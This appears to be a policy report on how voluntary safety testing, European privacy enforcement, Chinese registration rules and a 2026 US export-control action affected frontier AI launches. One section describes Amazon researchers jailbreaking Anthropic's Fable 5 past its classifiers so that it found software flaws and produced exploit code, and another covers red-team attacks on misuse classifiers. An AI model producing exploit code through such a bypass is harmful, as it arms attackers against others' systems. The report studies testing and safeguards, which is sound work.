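Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. The White House commitments required a report but set no deadline, so publishing a model card after 22 days arguably satisfied them. In Seoul, Google agreed to assess risks before deployment, and it said it had done so. The best-supported charge concerns its promise to explain how governments take part in testing. Google took five months to give a clear answer, and did so only after reporters asked repeatedly. The Seoul text sets no deadline for that explanation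 either, but the answer is of little use to people deciding whether to trust a model if it comes after hundreds of millions have had access to it.

Google's "experimental" label might have been reasonable for a small trial, but Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared the release to selling a car and asking drivers to report when the brakes fail. California's law now counts most access for outside users as deployment, whatever the developer calls it.

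The letter arguably also put too much weight on launch day. Some dangers, such as theft of the model or harmful behaviour inside the company, arise before the public has access, and a report timed to the launch comes too late for those. But this is a reason to report earlier and doesn't excuse reporting later.

The promises did not delay Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model before its first model card was ready, which it could do because nothing it had signed required the card to come first. Waiting for the card would have delayed the launch by up to 22 days, or less if more staff had worked on the card.

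### How long outside testers had

Developers and testers rarely publish when access began and ended. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. One GPT-4 tester recalled having six months, while some o3 testers had less than a week. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. That explanation is plausible for routine tests that a company can rerun on each new model, but less convincing for the search for unfamiliar dangers, which depends on people having time to try things and follow up odd results.

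Charnock and colleagues reported that outside testers had a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that short testing windows were not unique to OpenAI. The British institute had zero days with Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Google hasn't given dates for the three private testers it named.

By 2026 the US government was testing far more models, but it was no clearer how long each test lasted. CAISI had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements. NIST does not report how many of them finished before release or how many days each one took. The executive order of June 2026 limits the testing window to 30 days but does not guarantee a useful minimum.

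British access to models before release became less secure during the same period. The AI Security Institute did not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia*, a Portuguese report that relies on the *Financial Times*. A British government source told that newspaper that officials feared the refusal was "a sign of what is to come". More broadly, they worried that American companies were becoming more restrictive towards foreign institutions, in line with the Trump administration's outlook.

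Anthropic's reason is unclear from the public record. The American limits that complicated the EU's talks over Mythos may have influenced the company here too, although officials had eased them by September. Anthropic may also have wanted to release 5.1 quickly, or regarded it as a small change from Mythos 5. The British government had no power to insist, and Anthropic released the model on its own schedule.

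### Whether testers could delay a launch or change a model

No published term in any of these agreements lets an outside tester delay a launch. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAISI Reaches All Five Frontier Labs*, a vendor's analysis, concludes that CAISI has no statutory power to delay or block a model, or to publish its findings without the developer's cooperation. The announcements support the conclusion about delaying or blocking models, since they mention only "voluntary product improvements". However, the agreements themselves could still contain a waiting period or a duty to respond that the announcements omit.

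A tester can still influence a launch by finding a problem the developer doesn't want in the released product. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that its engineers had fixed them within one business day of the report. Anthropic said the same month that the American and British institutes had attacked early versions of its misuse classifiers before deployment, and that one jailbreak had led it to restructure the safeguards.

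These examples are good evidence that outside testing can change safeguards, but weaker evidence that it affects release dates. A repair that takes a day will seldom alter a launch, and Anthropic did not claim that the restructuring had postponed one. Both accounts also come from companies that have an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, and they would be less likely to describe a finding they chose to ignore. Outsiders could check these accounts only if developers published the testers' findings and the changes made in response, with dates.

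### Whether access should stay voluntary

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that developers give CAISI models with their safeguards removed. CAISI can examine these models in classified settings, where testers may use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers. A company might be slower to share such a model with an agency that could fine it for what the tests reveal. The 2024 agreements also gave the US government early access when Congress had passed no law requiring it. NIST says it drafted the agreements so they could adapt quickly as AI advances.

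Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and make it easier to use the same approach in several countries. Trying different methods matters because nobody is sure which tests are adequate. A law that specified today's tests in detail could require companies to keep running them after better ones existed.

However, a voluntary scheme works least well when a company has most to lose by cooperating. A developer in a close race, or one that expects its model to do badly, has the strongest reason to shorten the window or refuse access, as the British institute found with Mythos 5.1. A public promise can also reassure people without changing anything, as Wang and colleagues warn, because nobody has the job of checking it.

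Confidentiality also disadvantages buyers. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that companies deploying these models are not parties to the CAISI agreements and do not receive the findings. A hospital or bank may learn that the government tested a model but not what the tests found, so it cannot tell whether the result was clean or the developer disregarded a serious warning.

Some of these problems could be addressed whether access is voluntary or compulsory. A developer could keep dangerous details secret and still publish who tested the model, on which dates, with what level of access, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The 60 parliamentarians asked Google for much of this information in 2025. A legal right of access would deal with outright refusal, but to guarantee testing before release, a law would also have to specify when access begins and how long it lasts.

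## Launch dates compared across countries

The effects of binding rules are easier to test than those of voluntary promises, because a rule that delays models in one country should make them available later there than elsewhere. Researchers and journalists who have compared launch dates in the European Union and the United States mostly attribute the gaps to data-protection law. China is a clearer case because companies there need official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public.

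### How often models reach Europe late

The main study is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, whose authors include John Lidiard, a researcher on British AI policy. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares launch dates in the EU and UK with those in the United States. It found that 11% of the releases came late or never to the EU, and 7% to the UK. Markeviciute (2026) brought the study to a wide audience on 3 July 2026 in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

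GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases. This total appears to add the EU cases (11% of 375, or about 41) to the British ones (7%, or about 26), and to count twice any model delayed or withheld in both markets. GovAI "tentatively" attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, above all data-protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Roughly nine in ten releases reached the EU on time, and if regulation explains the same share of cases there as in the whole set, it held back about 9% of EU releases.

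The 11% includes both models released late and models never released, so it can't be converted into an average delay. GovAI judged the causes from public sources, and the main public source on why a company held something back is often the company's own statement. Models that handle images, audio or real-time video seem to have met more obstacles than text models. This is consistent with an explanation based on personal data, since faces and voices identify people more readily than text does.

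The study has not been formally peer reviewed. GovAI says in its conflict-of-interest statement that most of its money has come from the foundation Open Philanthropy and that it takes no donations from for-profit organisations. At the time, the chair of its advisory board also worked for DeepMind, which belongs to one of the four companies in the dataset, and GovAI required staff with conflicts to recuse themselves.

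Delays became rarer over the eight years. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a developer had delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests this was because companies had built up their legal departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators had explained how the law applied. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, although the data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned enforcement could still create barriers.

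### One launch, three delays

Anthropic opened its Claude app to EU users on 14 May 2024. Markeviciute (2025), in *Consumer waiting game*, counts a wait of 308 days from the American and British launch of Claude 2 on 11 July 2023. GovAI counts 71 days from the release of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model on an index of benchmark results. Software developers in the EU, though, got access to Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's programming interface on the same day as Americans.

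All three numbers are correct, but they measure different delays. The first is how long Europeans waited for the product, the second is how long they waited for the best model in it, and the third, zero, is how long a European firm had to wait to build Claude 3 Opus into its own software.

Other collections of launch dates are smaller and less systematic. Markeviciute's 2025 article claims that products typically reach the EU three to five months after the United States, and sometimes nearly a year after. Of the four AI launches on its list, only Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, falls in or near the typical range. OpenAI's video generator Sora took under three months, and Claude and the AI summaries in Google Search each took about ten months. The list also includes a social network, a satellite phone service and robot taxis. It contains only products that came late or not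 at all, so it cannot show how often products come late.

In a survey by The App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of small European technology firms said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American firms (Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The difference of about 16 points is a better guide to Europe's effect than the 60%, but it is weak evidence about frontier models because it concerns product development at small firms.

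### Other explanations for a gap

A developer may launch late in Europe because its model does not yet work well in languages such as Polish. Google added support for more than 40 languages to its chatbot Bard on the day it launched in the EU in July 2023, so language work may account for some of the delay. Language explains less of the delay in Ireland, where most people speak English. Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in Britain in October 2024 but not in Ireland until March 2025.

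Market size also explains the delays poorly. GovAI found more delays in the EU than in Britain, although the EU has more than six times Britain's population and a company that opened its largest markets first would launch there before Britain.

Computing power is a more plausible rival explanation for products that need a lot of it. OpenAI paused new sign-ups for Sora in December 2024 because demand exceeded its capacity. It had opened Sora in most countries where it offered ChatGPT, but the tool was still unavailable in the EU and UK the following January, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025) that blamed European law. A chip shortage alone would not obviously explain why those places were left out, though a company short of capacity may choose to launch last where the legal demands are hardest to meet.

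Competition law can delay a product even when nobody objects to its underlying model. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products, when it delayed Apple Intelligence in the EU in 2024. CEPA, a think tank, reported that Mac users in the EU could already use the features in English, while iPhone and iPad owners had to wait until April 2025. The Act's platform duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. This supports Apple's explanation, because the language, market and model were the same on both devices. It also shows why counting consumer products as models is misleading, since the model was already available on Macs in the EU and only its integration with the phone was missing.

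Companies may also hold a product back to bargain with lawmakers. CEPA reported that many European policymakers suspected this. Jowitt reported in *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, sharply criticised Apple's decision. In September 2024, Meta withheld new models from Europe and organised an open letter from more than 50 companies asking for clearer data rules.

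Delaying a release is an expensive way to lobby if the product earns money. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in June 2026 that developers have only a short period to earn high margins on a frontier model, and that each week of delay shortens it. Meta gave its Llama models away free, so withholding them cost it less revenue than withholding Claude would have cost Anthropic. Meta also had the highest rate of delayed or withheld releases in GovAI's data, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. This pattern is consistent with both bargaining and legal caution. Meta had reason to be cautious because it could not take back a model once people had downloaded it, and it wanted to train on its own users' posts.

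Britain and the EU offer the most informative comparison available, because they have broadly the same privacy law but different regulators. Britain kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when it left. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new multimodal Llama, which handles images as well as text, from the EU but release it in Britain "despite similar data protection laws" (ITPro, *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*). GovAI attributes the broader gap in releases to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies. How regulators apply a law therefore predicts delay better than its text does.

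Comparing launch dates across countries cannot reveal a delay that affects all of them equally. If a European requirement led a company to postpone a model worldwide by a month, there would be no gap between the European and American launch dates. Launch dates can establish who waited and for how long, but establishing why requires a record of what an authority asked for. Such a record exists for three European cases.

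### ChatGPT, Bard and Meta AI

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people what it does with the data. National regulators enforce it, and a company answers mainly to the regulator in the member state where it has its European headquarters. For Google and Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

#### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

OpenAI had no EU headquarters when ChatGPT launched, so any national regulator in the EU could act. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy because ChatGPT did not comply with the GDPR and Italian privacy law, according to *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024). Ten days earlier, a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had shown no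 legal basis for collecting training data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to people in Italy the next day.

In April the regulator set out what OpenAI had to do to return. It had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data, and show it before sign-up
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest", instead of a contract with users, as its legal basis for training
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and ask for corrections or deletion
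- ask for users' ages at once, and introduce a proper age check by the end of September
- run a publicity campaign in the Italian media.

Most of the deadlines in Italy's order fell on 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 28 days after closing it. It had added the notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age. It said it could delete false statements about people but had no technical way to correct them, and the regulator let the service return anyway. OpenAI offered the objection form across Europe, so users in countries that had never lost access also benefited from the order.

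The order removed the product from Italy, but the model behind it stayed available there through Microsoft's Bing search engine. Many Italians also got around the block. In a 2023 working paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked more than 8,000 programmers and found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

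The legal case continued after the 28 days. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. ActuIA reports that a Rome court overturned the fine in early 2026 on procedural grounds, because Ireland had become OpenAI's main regulator in February 2024. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

#### Bard in the EU, 2023

Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and extended it to 180 countries and territories on 10 May, leaving out the EU. In June it told the Irish Data Protection Commission that it meant to launch in the EU that week. The commission replied publicly that it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data-protection impact assessment, in which a company sets out a product's risks to privacy. Google postponed the launch and released Bard in the EU on 13 July.

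The EU launch came 114 days after the first American launch and 64 days after the May expansion. The commission's intervention accounts for about 30 of those days, but nothing shows that the commission caused the earlier delay. Google may have stayed out of the EU in May because it expected such a request, or because it had not finished adding language support. Before launching there, Google gave users more information and control over their data, and it agreed to report to the commission three months after the launch.

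The GDPR does not generally require companies to get approval from Ireland's Data Protection Commission before a launch. The commission still got Google to delay, because it could have opened an investigation immediately if Google had ignored it.

#### Meta AI in the EU, 2024 and 2025

Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. In May 2024 it sent Europeans more than two billion notifications that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they filled in a form to object. On 14 June, after talks with the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta paused the plan and said it could not launch the assistant in Europe for now.

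Accounts of the pause differ. CEPA wrote that the commission had told Meta the plan violated the GDPR. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* reports a claim by the chief executives of Meta and Spotify, Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, that regulators ordered the pause because they could not agree on how to apply the law. The commission itself welcomed "the decision by Meta" to pause after intensive engagement. All three accounts could describe a request from a regulator with the power to investigate.

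Meta AI reached the EU on 20 March 2025, 279 days after the pause and about 18 months after the American launch. It could chat in six languages but not create images. Meta had said in 2024 that a product without European data would be second-rate, yet the version it launched had not been trained on Europeans' posts. That training began only in late May 2025, with a simpler objection form and longer notice. The regulator's request had concerned the training, so it appears that Meta could have launched a similar assistant months earlier and chose to wait. In December 2024, the EU's privacy regulators accepted in a joint opinion that "legitimate interest" could sometimes justify AI training, which may have made Meta more confident.

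Britain's regulator had also asked Meta to pause in June 2024. Meta resumed its British plans that September and launched the assistant there on 9 October, 162 days before its EU launch. In Brazil, where the privacy law is modelled partly on the GDPR, the regulator banned the training in early July 2024, and Meta switched off its generative AI tools. The regulator lifted the ban at the end of August, once Meta had agreed to inform users better, and Meta AI launched there on the same day as in Britain. Both regulators reached an arrangement within about three months, which suggests that much of the EU's longer wait came from the time 27 countries' regulators needed to agree.

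| Case | What the authority wanted | Days lost | What changed in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Notice, legal basis, rights to object, age check | 28 | Notice, objection form, age question |
| Bard in the EU | Briefing and impact assessment | About 30 after the planned launch | More information and controls; later report to the regulator |
| Meta AI in the EU | Delay to training on users' posts | 279 after the pause, partly by Meta's choice | Text chat only at first; no training on EU users' posts at launch |

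### Cases since late 2024

Meta next used a licence to withhold models from the EU. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the Llama 3.2 terms, which deny rights to the multimodal models to anyone living in the EU and any company with its main office there. Smaller text-only models remained available. The restriction exempts people who use a product that contains the multimodal models, so someone in Paris could use an American app built on these models, but a company based there could not build one. Meta put the same restriction on Llama 4 in April 2025. A dataset would record both as not released in the EU, though people there could use them indirectly.

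A different law, the AI Act, may have delayed the EU launch of OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT. The Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, and lawyers were unsure whether the ban would cover a model that can hear a speaker's tone. Paying users in the United States got the feature in late September 2024. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, dates the EU announcement to 22 October, about four weeks later. The ban did not take effect until February 2025, so a September launch could not have broken it. If the Act caused the delay, it was because of uncertainty about whether the feature would be legal once the ban took effect.

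When Italy's regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company, unlike OpenAI, answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. In South Korea DeepSeek cooperated, suspending new downloads of its app on 15 February. It resumed them 72 days later, on 28 April, after revising its privacy policy and letting users refuse the use of their prompts for training. In both countries anyone with suitable hardware could still download the model's weights and run it.

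Regulators have also changed what developers do without affecting a launch. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* notes that X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its Grok model after the Irish commission took it to court. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office spent two years examining the largest developers and published its results on 8 October 2026. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) lists ten developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that made or promised changes such as clearer privacy notices and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The office paused its work with an eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into Grok. A study of launch dates would miss even the changes that companies have already made.

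GovAI concludes that by 2026 US national-security concerns may have become a bigger barrier to European access to frontier AI than European regulation. It cites models that developers released only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, and the American export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

### China's registration before public launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Officials have read that phrase broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots.

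The measures call this a filing and do not explicitly require companies to wait for approval. But because of how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the process, companies do not open a covered service to the public until they have a registration number. A company first assesses its own service and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its user terms, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the file and tests the model, then passes the application to the national office, which issues the number.

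#### What the service has to pass

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses. The company writes its own bank of questions covering these risks and updates it at least once a month.

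| Test | Questions in the bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refusals |

The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 sampled permitted ones. A company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political, because the permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The company must also check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

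The tests for Chinese registration mainly measure what a model says, while the evaluations that delay American frontier models mainly measure what a model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network. A Chinese registration is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from that kind of misuse, however long the registration took.

#### Approvals and waiting times

The first approvals came at the end of August 2023. On 31 August, Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu AI and MiniMax all opened chatbots to the public. Five competitors are unlikely to have finished on the same day by chance, so the shared date is strong evidence that at least some had been ready earlier and were waiting for approval. Baidu had presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March, 168 days before the public launch, and had admitted only invited users in between. Baidu spent some of that time improving the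 product, which it had shown in March only through recorded demonstrations, so 168 days is an upper limit on the delay the authorities caused.

The regulator had approved more than 40 models by late January 2024. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Its public list gives registration dates but not application dates, and it leaves out applicants who failed or gave up, so outsiders cannot calculate an average wait or a pass rate. The measures set no time limit. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the firm failed at first without a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed on the second try after a process that took months.

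An approval process with no deadline can also delay a product for reasons unrelated to the tests it requires. The same newspaper reported in June 2025 that the regulator was delaying an application by Apple and Alibaba for AI features on iPhones in China while China and the United States were in a trade dispute.

#### Exemptions and later rules

The measures exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore use a model internally, or sell it only abroad, without registering it. A firm that builds an app on a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure. The technical document requires firms that build on another company's model to use a registered one, which in practice rules out American models for public services.

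The 2023 measures remain the basis of the system. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers the same subjects as the technical document. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added the law's first reference to AI, in a general clause on supporting research and monitoring risks. They do not add a second approval before launch.

### Approval compared with legal risk

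A Chinese company knows that it is not allowed to launch a chatbot it has not registered, whereas a company subject to the GDPR has to estimate how likely a regulator is to object and what the consequences would be.

A company gains by delaying a European launch until guidance is clearer if the delay reduces expected penalties by more than the revenue it gives up. Suppose, for illustration, that a launch would earn €1 million a day, enforcement would cost €500 million, and a 60-day wait would cut the risk of enforcement from 20% to 5%. Waiting would save €75 million in expected penalties and give up €60 million in revenue, so the company would wait. If the launch earned €2 million a day, the company would launch immediately. The largest GDPR fines depend on worldwide turnover, not on a product's European revenue, so products that earn little in Europe are the most likely to launch there late.

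Companies put different values on these quantities, so the same law produces different launch dates. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models from the EU, while OpenAI offered GPT-4o, which also handles images, there. A requirement for approval before release leaves much less room for such differences, as the shared launch day in August 2023 suggests.

Delays caused by legal risk are also harder to trace. A registration number has a date, but a company that stays out of Europe on its lawyers' advice leaves no official record, and it may blame regulation for the delay when its product was not ready either. Vera Jourová, then a European commissioner, defended waits of "one, two months, half a year" as necessary to make sure that innovations do good, according to CEPA. That defence fits Bard, where the regulator asked for a document and got it. It is weaker for the Llama models, because no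 authority had examined them and Europeans lost the chance to build on them without any problem being fixed.

Legal uncertainty tends to shrink as regulators settle the first cases. In April 2023, Italy set conditions that showed every chatbot company what at least one European regulator would accept, and the joint opinion of December 2024 gave similar guidance on training with personal data. The fall in the number of delays GovAI counted is consistent with companies having learned from this guidance. China's published test thresholds also help applicants prepare, but each new public service still has to wait for regulators to issue its number.

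## How the US government changed two releases in June 2026

Unlike Chinese companies, American companies do not need a registration number before they open a chatbot to the public, and the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 expressly does not create a comparable requirement. Yet by the end of that month, federal officials had forced Anthropic to switch off two models that customers were already using and had persuaded OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a few partners before anyone else. Both companies published dated accounts, and officials responded to some of them, which makes it easier to establish who asked for what than launch dates alone would.

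### What the executive order set up

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer networks. Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access.

The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The EU and California base their thresholds on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can work out for itself. A threshold based on tested ability should identify dangerous models more accurately, but a developer can't know in advance where a classified threshold is set. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that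 agencies have no deadline for answering developers and have to share their assessments only "as appropriate", and that developers have little means of contesting a designation.

Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, though some news reports placed them before the public release. The public release may come much later because the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last. A developer that gave the government 30 days and its partners two weeks would release the model publicly 44 days after first giving the government access. It could finish its own tests and safeguards during that time, so the added delay might be much shorter.

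Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, concludes that the government cannot veto a release and that developers still control its date. But the clause only prevents officials from using the order itself as a source of licensing power, and section 5 preserves any powers Congress has granted in other laws. Wilson Sonsini noted that the clause does not address export controls, and that a model with hacking abilities at the covered level would be a strong candidate for them.

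Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, with 90 days of government access instead of 30. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony when Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks campaigned overnight against the draft. Trump postponed it and said he did not want a "blocker" in the race with China. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The access period shrank by two thirds after pressure from the companies it would apply to.

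Reactions to the signed version differed mainly over how voluntary it was. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it was voluntary in name only and that the label would let officials extend their control over time.

The agencies' 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Three days later, officials reviewed a draft framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework reportedly excludes open models, which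 developers are least able to withdraw after release because anyone can download the weights.

None of this existed in June. Officials dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI before they had a benchmark, a threshold or a procedure.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal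 jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of Amazon's report, and on Friday 12 June officials and Anthropic staff spoke by phone several times. At 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

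Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. American citizens could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality during use, so it cut off everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published a script that logged the shutdown minute by minute. The script lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

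Some secondary accounts date the directive to 18 June, but Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's public response are both dated 12 June. The 18 June date is from the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which raised questions about the new use of export law.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the following week, and the department lifted the restrictions in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, when Anthropic restored it after Lutnick had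 withdrawn the controls on both models the evening before.

The approved Mythos 5 users had lost access for two weeks, and Fable 5's customers for 19 days. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore access there "as quickly as possible".

### How serious the bypass was

The two sides disagreed about what Amazon's researchers had unlocked. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A jailbreak that reaches only into this margin can get past the classifiers without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon finding as a jailbreak of this kind.

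Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. If that is right, attackers could still get all the help described in the report from other models after Fable 5 was taken away.

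Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a great deal of revenue at stake, but it had some reason to be accurate because Amazon and the Commerce Department had the same report and could check the result. The comparison measures only what the researchers obtained, not what a patient attacker might have obtained by developing their method further.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. This contradicts Anthropic's description of routine defensive work. Amazon told Fox Business that it does not share details of its discussions with governments, so outsiders have no independent description of the bypass.

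Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, so the restored model is somewhat less useful to paying customers than it was before. The 99% figure applies only to this known technique and doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

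Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is surprising because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had just forced the model off the market. However, Anthropic gave no test results with its report. Strong safeguards can also have one serious weakness, so the researchers' assessment doesn't show that officials were wrong to worry about this bypass.

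After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such findings. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort a working attack then needs, and how easily others could discover it. If the first score is zero, the rating stops there and the finding counts as informational only. By Anthropic's comparison, the Amazon bypass would probably get this lowest rating. With an agreed scale, officials and the company might have had a technical question to settle on 12 June. But it would also matter who chose the models for comparison, and a government would be unlikely to leave that choice to the developer alone.

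### The government's account

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Bloomberg's reporters, who saw the same letter, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a danger but offered no facts showing that these models created it. That would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

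A senior administration official gave Fox Business a second reason for the controls, which was Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Multiple sources told the broadcaster that the government had made clear to Anthropic beforehand that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order. Officials believed that the company had brushed off their concerns and could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously.

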